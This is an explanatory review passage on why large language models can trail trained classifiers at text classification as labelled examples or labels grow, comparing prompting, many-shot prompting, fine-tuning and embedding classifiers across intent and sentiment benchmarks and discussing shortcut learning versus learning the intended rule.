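# Why large language models can underperform as text classifiers when examples or labels are numerous, and whether they match patterns or learn the intended rule

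## What is the intended rule behind a set of labelled examples?

Text classification is the task of giving each piece of text one label from a fixed list, called the label space. An email filter separates spam from everything else, a bank's chat assistant identifies which of several dozen requests a customer is making, and a survey researcher sorts free-text answers into categories before counting them. Whoever chose the labels has a rule in mind for assigning them, but few people write that rule down in full. More often they write a sentence or two of instruction, collect some correctly labelled texts, and leave a machine to infer the rest of the rule.

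For a long time, text classifiers were statistical models fitted to labelled texts. Large language models are neural networks trained on huge text collections to predict how a text continues. With these models, people can instead describe the task in words and have the model write the label.

### Ways to classify a text

A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction, the label names, perhaps a description of each label, and the text to classify. It has no labelled examples, so whatever the model associates with a label such as "refund" comes from its earlier, general training. A few-shot prompt adds some labelled examples, called demonstrations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, distinguishes these settings by the number of demonstrations and stresses that none of them changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Using the prompt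 to adapt a model to a task without changing its weights is called in-context learning.

Mechanically it is still text continuation. In the account that *Structured Prompting* (2022) gives, a template $T$ turns each labelled pair into a string such as "Sentence: ... Sentiment: Positive". The strings go into the prompt one after another, the new text $x$ follows with its label left blank, and the prediction is whichever label in the label space $\mathcal{Y}$ the model finds most probable as a continuation:

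$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c \in \mathcal{Y}} P_{\text{LM}}(c \mid Z, T(x))$$

where $Z$ is the string of demonstrations. Prompts of that period typically had room for 5 to 100 of them. Context windows have grown a great deal since, and Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, could test prompts with more than 2,000. Prompting with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations goes by the name of many-shot prompting.

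A classifier can use many more labelled examples than appear in any one prompt. Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, usually put only 20 demonstrations in the prompt, but chose them separately for each input by retrieving the labelled texts most similar to it. With ten labelled texts for each of 77 labels, such a system draws on 770 labelled examples.

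Fine-tuning spends the labelled examples differently. An optimiser adjusts the model's weights until its outputs match the labels, and the examples need not appear in any later prompt. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tried these treatments on one job, coding German survey answers about why people take part in surveys. Few-shot prompts generally beat zero-shot prompts there, and fine-tuning took a GPT model to a macro F1 of 0.87, 16 points above its few-shot result. (Macro F1 averages over the categories a score that penalises both missed and mistaken assignments.)

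Many trained classifiers are much smaller than the models people prompt. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, introduced an encoder, a network that processes a text in both directions at once and returns vectors instead of further text. To make a classifier of it, one adds a single output layer, the classification head, and fine-tunes the whole. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the standard design, the head takes the final vector $h$ of a special marker in the input and returns a probability for every label in one pass. In its usual form,

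$$p(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ has one row of weights per label, $b$ is a vector of offsets, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. An ordinary head of this kind never receives the names of the labels. Rename "refund" to "label 4" and the same training run produces the same classifier, because everything the head encodes about refunds comes from the labelled texts. A prompted model has the name to go on as well.

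A classifier can also use an encoder without changing its weights. An embedding is a vector that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new text the label of the closest labelled text or texts, while logistic regression fits a head like the one above to the fixed vectors. Methods that use fixed embeddings take little compute and can compete with full fine-tuning. In *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020), a small network trained on fixed embeddings with ten examples for each of 77 labels reached 85.19% accuracy, compared with 83.42% for a fully fine-tuned BERT.

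These methods therefore often have different amounts of information when they are compared. El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026) acknowledge in *The Embedder's Dilemma* that their nearest-neighbour classifiers used the full labelled training set, while the language models received label names, a task description and at most five examples. A performance gap between two such pipelines may be what a practitioner needs to know, but it is weaker evidence of which model would do better given the same information.

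### Two datasets and two senses of "intent"

Much of the evidence comes from intent classification, which *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) defines as identifying which of a fixed set of actions a user wants to take. The paper's dataset, CLINC150, has 150 intent classes in ten domains, with 150 queries for each class. For example, the query "how high are the rewards on my discover card" is labelled "rewards balance". Another 1,200 queries, such as "how are my sports teams doing", are out-of-scope, meaning they belong to none of the classes. When Larson and colleagues trained BERT with out-of-scope queries as an extra class, it labelled 96.9% of the in-scope queries correctly but identified only 40.3% of the out-of-scope ones. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) points out that some earlier work on clustering discards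 the out-of-scope queries, so two results on CLINC150 might not be for the same task.

BANKING77, from Casanueva and colleagues, contains 13,083 customer queries from a single domain, banking, in 77 intent classes, some of which partly overlap. "Could you assist me in finding my lost card?" is labelled "card lost". "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" is labelled "link to existing card", although it also contains the words "lost card".

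The terms "intended rule" and "intent class" are easy to confuse. An intent class, such as "card lost", is a label for what the customer wants. The intended rule is what the dataset's designers had in mind when they decided that a message about a card the customer has already found belongs in a different class. Sentiment tasks and spam filters also have intended rules, even though they have no intent classes.

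Label names convey part of the intended rule, but how much they convey varies by task. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that zero-shot prompting matched or beat a fine-tuned encoder on sentiment, whereas fine-tuned encoders outperformed most prompted models on genre and topic. The paper suggests that sentiment is broad enough for a capable model to interpret from the label definitions, while the genre and topic labels follow specific guidelines. This interpretation of the scores was not tested separately, but it fits the BANKING77 example, where the phrase "card lost" leaves it unclear how to label a message about a card that has turned up again.

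### Six support tickets

Suppose a shop wants refund requests to go to a separate team, and supplies six old tickets as examples.

| Ticket | Label |
|---|---|
| My order arrived smashed and I want my money back. | refund |
| Please return the payment for order 5518, I was charged twice. | refund |
| I cancelled this order on Monday. When do I get my £40 back? | refund |
| How do I change my password? | not refund |
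| The app crashes when I open the settings page. | not refund |
| Do you have a shop in Leeds? | not refund |

The shop's rule is to label a ticket "refund" if the customer is asking for money back. A rule that labels a ticket "refund" if it contains the word "order" also fits all six tickets, and so does one that labels it "refund" if it has at least ten words. The pairing of texts and labels doesn't favour any of these rules. A reason to prefer one must come from elsewhere, such as the wording of the label, an instruction, or the learner's inductive bias, which is its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others.

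Testing on more tickets from the same queue does little to show which rule a model has learned. If every refund request in that queue mentions an order and no other ticket does, both rules score 100%. Suppose instead that 50 of 1,000 new tickets are exceptions to this pattern. The keyword rule then scores 95%, the same as a model that applies the shop's own rule but makes ordinary mistakes on 5% of tickets.

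Testing on tickets where the rules disagree can tell them apart. Two examples are "Where is my order?", which contains the keyword but doesn't request money, and "You billed me for a plan I never took, please pay me back", which requests money without using the keyword. The keyword rule gets all 50 exceptions wrong, while the model with the shop's rule and the same 5% error rate should get 47 or 48 right.

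Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, state the idea exactly. Take two rules $h_1$ and $h_2$, each of which assigns every text a 0 or a 1. Choose demonstrations on which both rules give the correct label, so that $y = h_1(x) = h_2(x)$ throughout. Then build a disambiguating test from inputs on which $h_1(x) \neq h_2(x)$, and measure how often the classifier $f$ agrees with each rule:

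$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)]$$

With only two labels, every prediction agrees with exactly one of the rules, so the two accuracies add up to 1. The test set also has to be balanced. If most of its tickets contained the word "order", a model that always answered "refund" would seem to follow the keyword rule. On a balanced set it scores 0.5, which counts as no preference. Si and colleagues give the example of positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0. The label a model gives to a positive restaurant review then shows whether it classifies by sentiment or by topic. GPT-3 classified by sentiment, which would be the wrong rule for someone who wanted the reviews sorted by topic, even though the examples fit both rules equally well.

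In the ticket example, the association between "order" and refunds is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the data but is not part of the shop's rule. The keyword rule is a shortcut, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define as a rule that succeeds on data like the training examples but fails on data that differ systematically. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, describe a subtler shortcut for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which is to say yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. A model using this shortcut would wrongly conclude that "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" implies "The actor encouraged the lawyer".

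Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different source or mix than the examples did. If the shop adds an "order number" line to its contact form, every new ticket will contain the word "order", and the keyword rule will send them all to the refunds team. Not every such change exposes the shortcut. Tickets from a second shop are also out-of-distribution, but if its customers mention orders only when they want their money back, the two rules will still give the same labels.

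People also struggle to identify the intended rule when the examples fit more than one. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) wrote sentences with two features each, such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. Participants received one example per class and an instruction with the relevant category blanked out. They scored about 50%, except when the hidden feature was negation, which they identified every time. When the instruction named the category, they scored perfectly on all but one of the six tasks. Tamkin and colleagues add that further examples identify the right feature only if they include cases where the competing features don't occur together. A thousand more tickets in which "order" and refunds coincide would still not show which of the two determines the label. So when a model misses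 the intended rule after examples like these, the examples may be at fault.

### Three claims about underperformance

The complaint that language models do badly at classification when examples or labels are numerous bundles together three claims:

- Trained classifiers overtake prompted models as labelled data grows.
- Adding demonstrations to a prompt stops helping, or starts to hurt.
- Accuracy falls as the number of labels grows.

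Whether a prompted model improves with more demonstrations is a separate question from whether it beats a fine-tuned classifier. In Bertsch and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on many datasets was still rising with thousands of demonstrations, but on most datasets the best results came from full fine-tuning on far more examples than fit in a prompt. Milios and colleagues tested the language model LLaMA-7B on HWU64, a dataset with 64 intent classes, and found that it lost some accuracy once its prompt held more than a certain number of demonstrations. With 20 demonstrations, though, it scored 87.55%, slightly above the 86.93% that DeBERTa, an encoder in the BERT line, reached after fine-tuning on the same pool of ten examples per class.

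The number of labels alone does not determine how hard a task is. Bertsch and colleagues used two versions of TREC, a set of questions, one with 6 broad labels and one with 50 narrow ones. With randomly chosen demonstrations, the model Qwen2.5-7B had a best accuracy of 94.68% on the broad labels and 83.40% on the narrow ones. But it reached 93.16% on CLINC150, which has 151 labels including the out-of-scope class. A large number of labels also does not always make fine-tuning better than prompting. On CLINC150, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B never beat prompting it with the same number of examples.

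None of these results alone shows that a model is matching surface patterns. A model could apply the intended rule correctly and still lose points because nothing in its prompt shows where the boundary between two labels lies, or because it writes a label that is not on the list. When Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B more demonstrations from CLINC150, for example, at least part of the gain came from fewer invalid labels.

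A high score is weak evidence that a classifier has learned the intended rule. Milios and colleagues tested a baseline that copies the label of the most similar text in the pool. It has no rule about cards or top-ups, but with ten examples per class it scored 85.39% on BANKING77. Copying works better when test queries resemble training queries. To reduce this effect in CLINC150, Larson and colleagues kept all the in-scope queries from any one crowd worker in the same part of the data, so that a classifier could not use that worker's habits of phrasing at test time. It could still use habits that the workers shared.

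## Do trained classifiers overtake language models as labelled data grows?

Prompted language models usually lead when labelled texts are scarce, but on most tasks researchers have tested, trained classifiers overtake them as the number of labelled texts grows. The number needed ranges from a handful to several thousand, and on a few tasks the trained classifier still trailed with all the labelled data available. In most of these comparisons, the language model received few or none of the labelled texts, so the results can't show which kind of model makes better use of them.

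### Recent comparisons

In August 2026 El Assadi and colleagues compared ten language models with 26 embedding models on tasks that included eight classification tasks. Salesforce's embedding model SFR-2 did best on these eight, averaging 90.8% accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier applied to its embeddings. The best language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 85.2% with zero-shot prompts.

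| Task | Labels | Gemini 3.1 Pro | SFR-2 | SFR-2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet sentiment | 3 | 64.2 | 78.9 | 14.7 |
| MassiveScenario | 18 | 79.4 | 90.5 | 11.1 |
| Amazon counterfactuals | 2 | 84.8 | 92.7 | 7.9 |
| BANKING77 | 77 | 85.0 | 90.1 | 5.1 |
| MTOP domains | 11 | 95.5 | 98.3 | 2.8 |
| Toxic comments | 2 | 89.6 | 91.9 | 2.3 |
| MassiveIntent | 60 | 84.9 | 86.3 | 1.4 |
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 98.0 | 97.6 | −0.4 |

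El Assadi and colleagues' scores don't support their claim that the gap widens on fine-grained tasks such as BANKING77 and MassiveIntent. SFR-2 led by 5.1 points on BANKING77, which has 77 labels, but by only 1.4 on MassiveIntent, which has 60. Its largest lead was on tweet sentiment, which has three. MassiveScenario and MassiveIntent come from the same dataset, yet the lead is far larger on MassiveScenario, which has fewer labels. Something other than the number of labels must account for most of the variation in SFR-2's lead across these eight tasks.

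All ten language models, from six separate families, scored between 61.2% and 64.2% on the tweet sentiment task. This narrow range suggests that the models interpret the sentiment labels similarly to one another but differently from the annotators. A nearest-neighbour classifier can pick up the annotators' habits by copying their labels. But the labelled texts were not enough on their own, because 15 of the 26 embedding models had the same ones and scored below every language model on this task. El Assadi and colleagues acknowledge that the leading embedding models had already trained on data that overlaps with these domains and label spaces, so part of their lead reflects familiarity with similar tasks.

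The larger caveat is that only the embedding-based classifiers had the labelled training set. El Assadi and colleagues tested whether a few labelled examples would help a language model by giving five to Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model. Accuracy barely changed on IMDB (97.6% to 97.4%) and fell on toxic comments (90.0% to 83.8%) and tweet sentiment (70.0% to 68.2%). The same model's baseline on tweet sentiment was 63.0% in the main results but 70.0% in this test, so changes of a point or two deserve little weight.

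On BANKING77, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 16.5%. El Assadi and colleagues conclude from these tests that more examples would probably not help. That conclusion seems too strong, because the prompt's five demonstrations can illustrate at most five of the 77 labels, and the drop may mean that this particular prompt misled the model about which answers it could give. Bertsch and colleagues used far longer prompts and found that accuracy kept rising on many datasets.

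Reducing the model's reasoning, the text it generates before answering, changed accuracy by less than one point on the three classification tasks tested. This was a mild test, since the lower setting removed only 12 to 30% of the reasoning on those tasks.

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared prompting with full fine-tuning, using much larger training sets. Valdes Gonzalez fine-tuned three encoders (BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and DistilBERT) on four standard datasets, and prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without demonstrations. Claude had the best prompted score on every dataset. The scores below are macro F1.

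| Dataset | Labels | Training texts | Best encoder | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 25,000 | 94.84 | 96.48 |
| SST-2 (short film-review phrases) | 2 | 47,144 | 94.42 | 94.41 |
| AG News (topics) | 4 | 120,000 | 94.63 | 91.35 |
| DBPedia (types of entity) | 14 | 560,000 | 99.40 | 98.83 |

Prompting won on IMDB, tied on SST-2 and lost on the other two. Demonstrations raised Claude's score by 2.6 points on SST-2, left it unchanged on IMDB and lowered it by 0.8 on AG News. Valdes Gonzalez attributes the AG News gap to a systematic mismatch between prompting and the boundaries of the topic labels. His experiments don't isolate that cause, but it is plausible. A report about the takeover of a software company could count as business or technology news, and a classifier can learn from 120,000 labelled articles which label this dataset favours.

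The case for trained classifiers may be stronger when a company invents its own categories. Thumbtack, an American marketplace for home services, needs to match a customer's description of a job with a type of professional, such as a handyman or a bathroom remodeller. Kokkodis, Demsyn-Jones and Raghavan (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, report that a classifier trained on embeddings had 49.5% higher accuracy at this than the best language-model prompts they tried. They argue that public benchmarks follow publicly shared definitions, but a company's labels often don't. A language model learns what a handyman is from its general training, but not which jobs Thumbtack sends to one. The company deployed a version of the classifier, and live tests agreed with the offline results.

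These results continue a pattern from 2024, when Bucher and Martini found that fine-tuned encoders beat zero-shot prompting on every benchmark they tried. El Assadi and colleagues give the margins as 5 to more than 75 F1 points, depending on how fine-grained the task was. Edwards and Camacho-Collados also found that year that smaller fine-tuned models could still outperform larger ones with few-shot prompts. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The more recent gaps are mostly smaller, though the tasks differ too much for a precise comparison.

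### How many labelled texts does it take?

The often-quoted figure of 100 labelled texts comes from *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024). The paper compares general models with classifiers trained on subsets that grow from ten labelled texts to the full dataset. The break-even point is the number of labelled texts after which the trained classifier has the higher average macro F1. The general models included GPT-4o-mini and several open models with 7 to 13 billion weights. The table gives the break-even points for a fine-tuned encoder against the best general model on each dataset.

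| Dataset | Task | Labels | Against zero-shot | Against few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | intent | 7 | 30 | 50 |
| TREC | question type | 6 | 30 | 250 |
| DBPedia | type of entity | 14 | 40 | 50 |
| AG News | news topic | 4 | 40 | 300 |
| MRPC | do two sentences mean the same? | 2 | 350 | 375 |
| CoLA | is the sentence grammatical? | 2 | 350 | 500 |
| SST-2 | sentiment | 2 | 350 | 9,000 |
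| BoolQ | yes/no questions about a passage | 2 | 4,250 | 5,000 |

Because the results vary so much, the average of 100 is a poor guide to any single task. The encoder also needed fewer labelled texts to overtake prompting on the datasets with more labels. On DBPedia it needed 40 texts, or fewer than three per label, to beat zero-shot prompting. Pecher and colleagues point out this contrast between binary and multi-class datasets, but the number of labels may not explain it. Three of the four binary tasks require the model to compare sentences, judge grammar or answer questions about a passage, while all four multi-class tasks require it to identify what a text or question is about. An encoder can probably learn to recognise a topic from a few typical texts more easily than it can learn to understand a passage.

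Those numbers are also averages over many runs. A single run depends on which texts happen to be in the training set and how the weights start out. Pecher and colleagues therefore calculated a more cautious break-even point, where the trained classifier's mean score minus one standard deviation exceeds the general model's mean plus one:

$$\mu_{\text{trained}} - \sigma_{\text{trained}} > \mu_{\text{general}} + \sigma_{\text{general}}$$

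By this standard, the number of labelled texts required typically doubles or triples. On SST-2 it rises from 350 to 900 against zero-shot prompting and from 9,000 to 20,000 against few-shot prompting. On CoLA the encoder never meets this standard against few-shot prompting, even with the full dataset.

A better language model also raises the number of labelled texts an encoder needs to catch up. On SST-2, an encoder trained on 9,000 labelled texts beat the best few-shot model in Pecher and colleagues' tests. Two years later, in Valdes Gonzalez's comparison, an encoder trained on 47,144 only matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. The set-ups differ, but one would expect the encoder to need more labels in the second study, since the prompted model was stronger and the encoders in both studies belong to the same generation.

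A classifier can also need less data if it starts from a language model's representation of the text. In the Bank of England working paper *Improving text classification*, Buckmann and Hill (2025) fitted a logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights, to the final vector from Llama 2 7B, a small open model. They compared it with the late-2023 version of GPT-4, used zero-shot, on 17 tasks with two to four labels. On most tasks, the regression needed at most 60 to 75 labelled texts per label to beat GPT-4. With 100 labelled texts in total, it averaged 80% accuracy, compared with 77% for GPT-4.

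Results again vary widely by task. The regression passed GPT-4 with one text per label when classifying tweets by their stance on atheism, where GPT-4 scored only 47%. It needed 125 texts per label for spam, and on four tasks it never caught up.

### What do the labelled texts add?

A prompted model has a head start because it can use the label names. If the annotators used the labels in the ordinary way, a zero-shot prompt may come close to the intended rule straight away. If they used them differently, the model has only the prompt to tell it so. A trained classifier lacks that head start, but each labelled text gives it more evidence of where the annotators drew the line. (Some of what it absorbs may be shortcuts.)

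Buckmann and Hill's method makes it possible to separate two things that labels contribute. Suppose the prompt asks whether a tweet is ironic, and let $e$ be the vector of 4,096 numbers that Llama 2 produces just before it answers. The model scores the answers "Yes" and "No" by multiplying this vector with a fixed vector for each one:

$$l_{+} = e \cdot e_{+}, \qquad l_{-} = e \cdot e_{-}$$

The answer is "Yes" if $l_{+}$ is larger than $l_{-}$. The logistic regression fits its own weights $a$ and offset $a_0$ to the labelled texts instead of using the fixed vectors. It answers "Yes" when $a_0 + a \cdot e$ is above zero. Buckmann and Hill also tried a restricted version that used only the two scores $l_{+}$ and $l_{-}$. This version can correct a model that answers "Yes" too readily, but it can't use any other information in $e$.

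The restricted version eventually did better than Llama 2's own answers, so part of the problem was a badly placed boundary. The full version did better still, averaging 80% with 100 labelled texts, compared with 62% for the model's own answers. Llama 2's internal representation therefore contained useful information about the correct label that was not reflected in its written answers. A prompted model can score poorly even when it represents the relevant features of the text internally.

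The instruction still mattered. When Buckmann and Hill removed it and gave the model only the sentence, the regression failed to match GPT-4 on nine of the 17 tasks, compared with four when the instruction was included. The instruction seems to make the relevant features more prominent in the vector, so the regression needs fewer labelled texts to find them. The task description and the labelled texts supply different information, and the best classifier in this study used both.

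One of the four tasks on which GPT-4 stayed ahead complicates the idea that trained classifiers win by learning the annotators' conventions. The task was to label statements about monetary policy by whether they favour tighter or looser policy, and the annotators worked from a detailed guide with separate definitions for eight subjects, such as house prices and the money supply. If conventions were all that mattered, the trained classifier should have done well. But it scored 63% with 400 labelled texts, while GPT-4 scored 67% with none. A few hundred examples may be too few to learn such a complicated rule from.

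### Does the older theory of generative classifiers explain the crossover?

Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan described a similar crossover in 2002, long before anyone prompted a language model. They compared two simple classifiers. Naive Bayes is a generative classifier, which means that it models how texts with each label are made up and then asks which label makes the new text most likely. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the features of a text, for example which words it contains, the prediction is

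$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} P(y) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(x_j \mid y)$$

Logistic regression is discriminative. It estimates $P(y \mid x)$ directly and makes no attempt to model the texts themselves.

The product in the formula treats the features as independent of each other once the label is known. This makes learning fast, because naive Bayes only has to estimate how often each word occurs under each label, but the independence assumption is usually false. If "order" and "number" nearly always appear together in refund requests, naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice, however much data it gets. Logistic regression fits all the weights together and can learn to discount the repetition, but it needs more examples to do this.

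Ng and Jordan showed that naive Bayes needs on the order of $\log n$ training examples to approach its final error, where $n$ is the number of features, while logistic regression needs on the order of $n$. Doubling the number of features therefore roughly doubles the number of examples logistic regression needs, but adds only a fixed number for naive Bayes. With unlimited data, logistic regression has an error at least as low as that of naive Bayes. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) extended the result on learning speed from two labels to any fixed number of labels.

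Neural networks show a similar pattern, with exceptions. *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a generative network did better than a discriminative one with little data on every dataset except AG News, and that the discriminative network did better with full training sets. In *Latent-Variable Generative Models for Data-Efficient Text Classification* (2019), the generative classifier mostly did better on small training sets, but not on the very smallest.

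Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, repeated the comparison with transformers, the architecture behind both BERT and today's language models. They trained every model from scratch on nine datasets, using training sets that ranged from 128 texts to the full dataset. The results depended on model size. One-layer models showed no crossover, because they all performed close to chance with little data and only the discriminative encoder improved as the data grew. With 12 layers, two kinds of generative model beat the encoder when data was scarce, as the older theory suggests.

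Ng and Jordan's result compares two classifiers that learn from the same labelled examples, so it doesn't apply when a prompted language model takes the place of naive Bayes. A zero-shot model learns from none of those examples, so it has no learning curve for the theorem to describe. Its initial advantage comes from pre-training on other text, which Kasa and colleagues removed by training from scratch.

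The reasons for the higher final error differ as well. Naive Bayes levels off because it assumes that features are independent given the label, whereas a prompted model may fall short because it applies a label name differently from the annotators. A clearer instruction could fix that mismatch but not the independence assumption. The two also usually classify in different ways. A generative classifier such as Naive Bayes starts with the label and calculates how likely the text is given each one, while a prompted model usually starts with the text and predicts the label. Kasa and colleagues call models trained with the label last "pseudo-generative".

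### What happens when both sides get the same labels?

If language models had a built-in disadvantage at classification, they should still trail trained classifiers after training on the same labelled texts. Maheshwari and Raina (2026) test this directly in *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification*. They built a classifier around the encoder RoBERTa and trained it on four news datasets. The classifier reads the label names along with a vector for the text. They then trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on the same data with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a limited number of added ones. The two models had about the same number of trainable weights.

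Before this training, Llama scored 13.7% on *New York Times* articles with a prompt, while the trained encoder scored 79.5%. After training, Llama reached 87.4%. It beat the encoder on all eight test datasets, by 3.3 to 14.8 points, including four with label sets that neither model had trained on. For this model, at least, the original gap came from a lack of training on the task rather than an inability to classify. The encoder was much faster to train, taking about 0.6% of the time Llama needed for one pass through the training data.

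Maheshwari and Raina tested only models of around a billion weights. They also scored Llama during training only on the label it produced. This makes it a discriminative classifier in Ng and Jordan's sense, even though it writes its answer as text. The distinction between generative and discriminative classifiers is therefore not the same as the one between language models and encoders.

Pecher and colleagues also tuned larger language models on the labelled texts, including two with 7 billion weights. With as few as ten labelled texts, the tuned models already performed close to their level with the full dataset. They stayed ahead of fine-tuned encoders up to about 5,000 labelled texts on average, but the encoders eventually passed them on all eight datasets, needing 40 texts on SNIPS and 20,000 on SST-2. The early plateau suggests that a little tuning taught the models how to respond to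 the task, and that they gained little from thousands more labelled texts.

These two studies used different models, tasks and training methods, so we can't tell from them whether a large language model keeps its lead when labels are very plentiful. In both, training on the labels removed most of the disadvantage seen with zero-shot prompts. Fine-tuning a GPT model also beat few-shot prompting in the German survey study.

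Another way to give both methods similar supervision is to put labelled texts in the language model's prompt. Buckmann and Hill gave Llama 2 two to five demonstrations per label and compared its answers with those of a regression fitted to the same number of texts. The prompted model was consistently better on only two of six datasets, where the benefit of adding demonstrations appeared to level off at five per label. Milios and colleagues had more success retrieving demonstrations separately for each input.

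### Which tasks still favour prompting?

Prompting does best when the label names already express most of the intended rule. The clearest case is sentiment in full-length film reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat encoders trained on 25,000 IMDB reviews, and GPT-4 kept its lead on film reviews in the Bank of England study, by 92% to 91%. This advantage doesn't extend to tweet sentiment. IMDB is an old public dataset, so a language model may have seen it during training. Pecher and colleagues found that general models were much more competitive on datasets they had probably seen before, so some of these wins may not carry over to a company's private data.

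Prompting also works better on tasks that depend on understanding a passage, such as BoolQ, until there are thousands of labelled texts. When the label set changes often, a prompted model needs only a new list of labels, while an ordinary classification head must be retrained. Maheshwari and Raina's encoder avoids retraining by taking the label names as input, but its accuracy dropped to between 38% and 63% on three of the four unfamiliar datasets.

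On IMDB, Claude's best score was 1.6 points above RoBERTa's. But Valdes Gonzalez estimates that a million requests would cost about $2,120 with the prompt that produced that score and $33 with RoBERTa.

The case for prompting is most obvious when a task has no labelled texts, but Buckmann and Hill point out that this situation rarely lasts, because anyone who relies on a classifier needs labelled texts to measure its accuracy. If a classifier gets 75% of its test texts right, the 95% confidence interval is 18 points wide with 100 texts and 11 with 250. Once there were enough labelled texts to tell reliably which method was better, the regression matched or beat GPT-4 on 16 of their 17 datasets.

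## Does adding examples to the prompt keep helping?

Few of the comparisons above gave a language model more than a handful of labelled examples. When researchers have put hundreds or thousands in the prompt, accuracy has usually risen substantially before levelling off, especially on tasks with many labels. But accuracy can also fall, sometimes after only a few examples, depending on the model, the task and how the prompt is put together.

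### Gains with thousands of demonstrations

The main evidence that adding examples keeps helping comes from a 2024 study by Bertsch and colleagues. They tested a version of Llama 2 7B that can read up to 80,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on five datasets with between 6 and 151 labels. Increasing the number of randomly chosen examples from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average, and by 50.8 points on the dataset that gained most. They also tested four other models. With randomly chosen examples, no model's accuracy on its longest prompt was more than 2.3 points below its best, and none of these drops was statistically significant.

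Bertsch and colleagues allowed the models to output only valid labels, so the gains can't come from learning to output valid labels. But their results cover only tasks that a model can at least begin to do from a few examples. LongICLBench, a benchmark from the same year, includes tasks on which longer prompts didn't reliably help. Bertsch and colleagues left such tasks out, on the grounds that models either scored near zero on them with short prompts or were already getting worse over the first ten demonstrations.

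Accuracy levelled off sooner for stronger models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B were tested with 50 to 3,000 demonstrations from CLINC150, and their accuracy stopped rising early in that range. These results come from single runs in which outputs were not restricted to valid labels.

Fine-tuning the same Llama 2 model needed more data to match the long prompts. Full fine-tuning eventually surpassed them on most datasets, but LoRA fine-tuning usually never caught up, even with additional examples. A long prompt adds computation for every text the model classifies, so Bertsch and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be a better choice than prompting with 1,000.

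### Plateaus and falls

*Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also used BANKING77, giving Llama 3.1 8B up to 70 demonstrations for each of the 77 labels, or 5,390 in all. The paper reports a plateau at around 50 to 70 per label. Accuracy was 80.8% with 50 per label and 82.3% with 70, a difference smaller than the 2 to 3% variation from shuffling the demonstrations. The prompt with 70 per label filled the model's context window, so the experiment couldn't test larger numbers. The larger Llama 3.3 70B did better with small and moderate numbers of demonstrations but lost accuracy on the longest prompt.

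Those scores come from a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. The version without that training scored 35.9% with the same number of demonstrations, whereas Bertsch and colleagues' Llama 2 model reached 88.1% on this dataset. One likely reason for the gap is that Bertsch and colleagues allowed their model to output only valid labels. Such set-up details can matter more than thousands of extra demonstrations.

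The number of labels affects where a plateau appears. *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) tested models with random demonstrations on detecting advertisements for illegal goods and services. Most models stopped improving at 16 to 32 demonstrations when they only had to separate illicit from harmless texts, but the models were still improving at 128 when they had to choose among 13 categories. The two-label task levelled off at 8 to 16 demonstrations per label, and 128 demonstrations spread over 13 labels is only about 10 per label, so the larger task may not have reached its plateau yet.

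Accuracy sometimes starts to fall as more examples are added. In *AdapShot*, Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and on the grammar task CoLA. Both tasks have two labels. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct label.

| Demonstrations | QNLI, Qwen2.5-7B | QNLI, Llama 3.2 3B | CoLA, Qwen2.5-7B | CoLA, Llama 3.2 3B |
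|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3 | 50.8 | 16.9 | 42.1 |
| 8 | 54.1 | 51.7 | 48.4 | 44.9 |
| 256 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 48.8 | 52.8 |
| 512 | 76.8 | 57.9 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| 1,024 | 66.7 | 52.6 | 55.0 | 53.3 |

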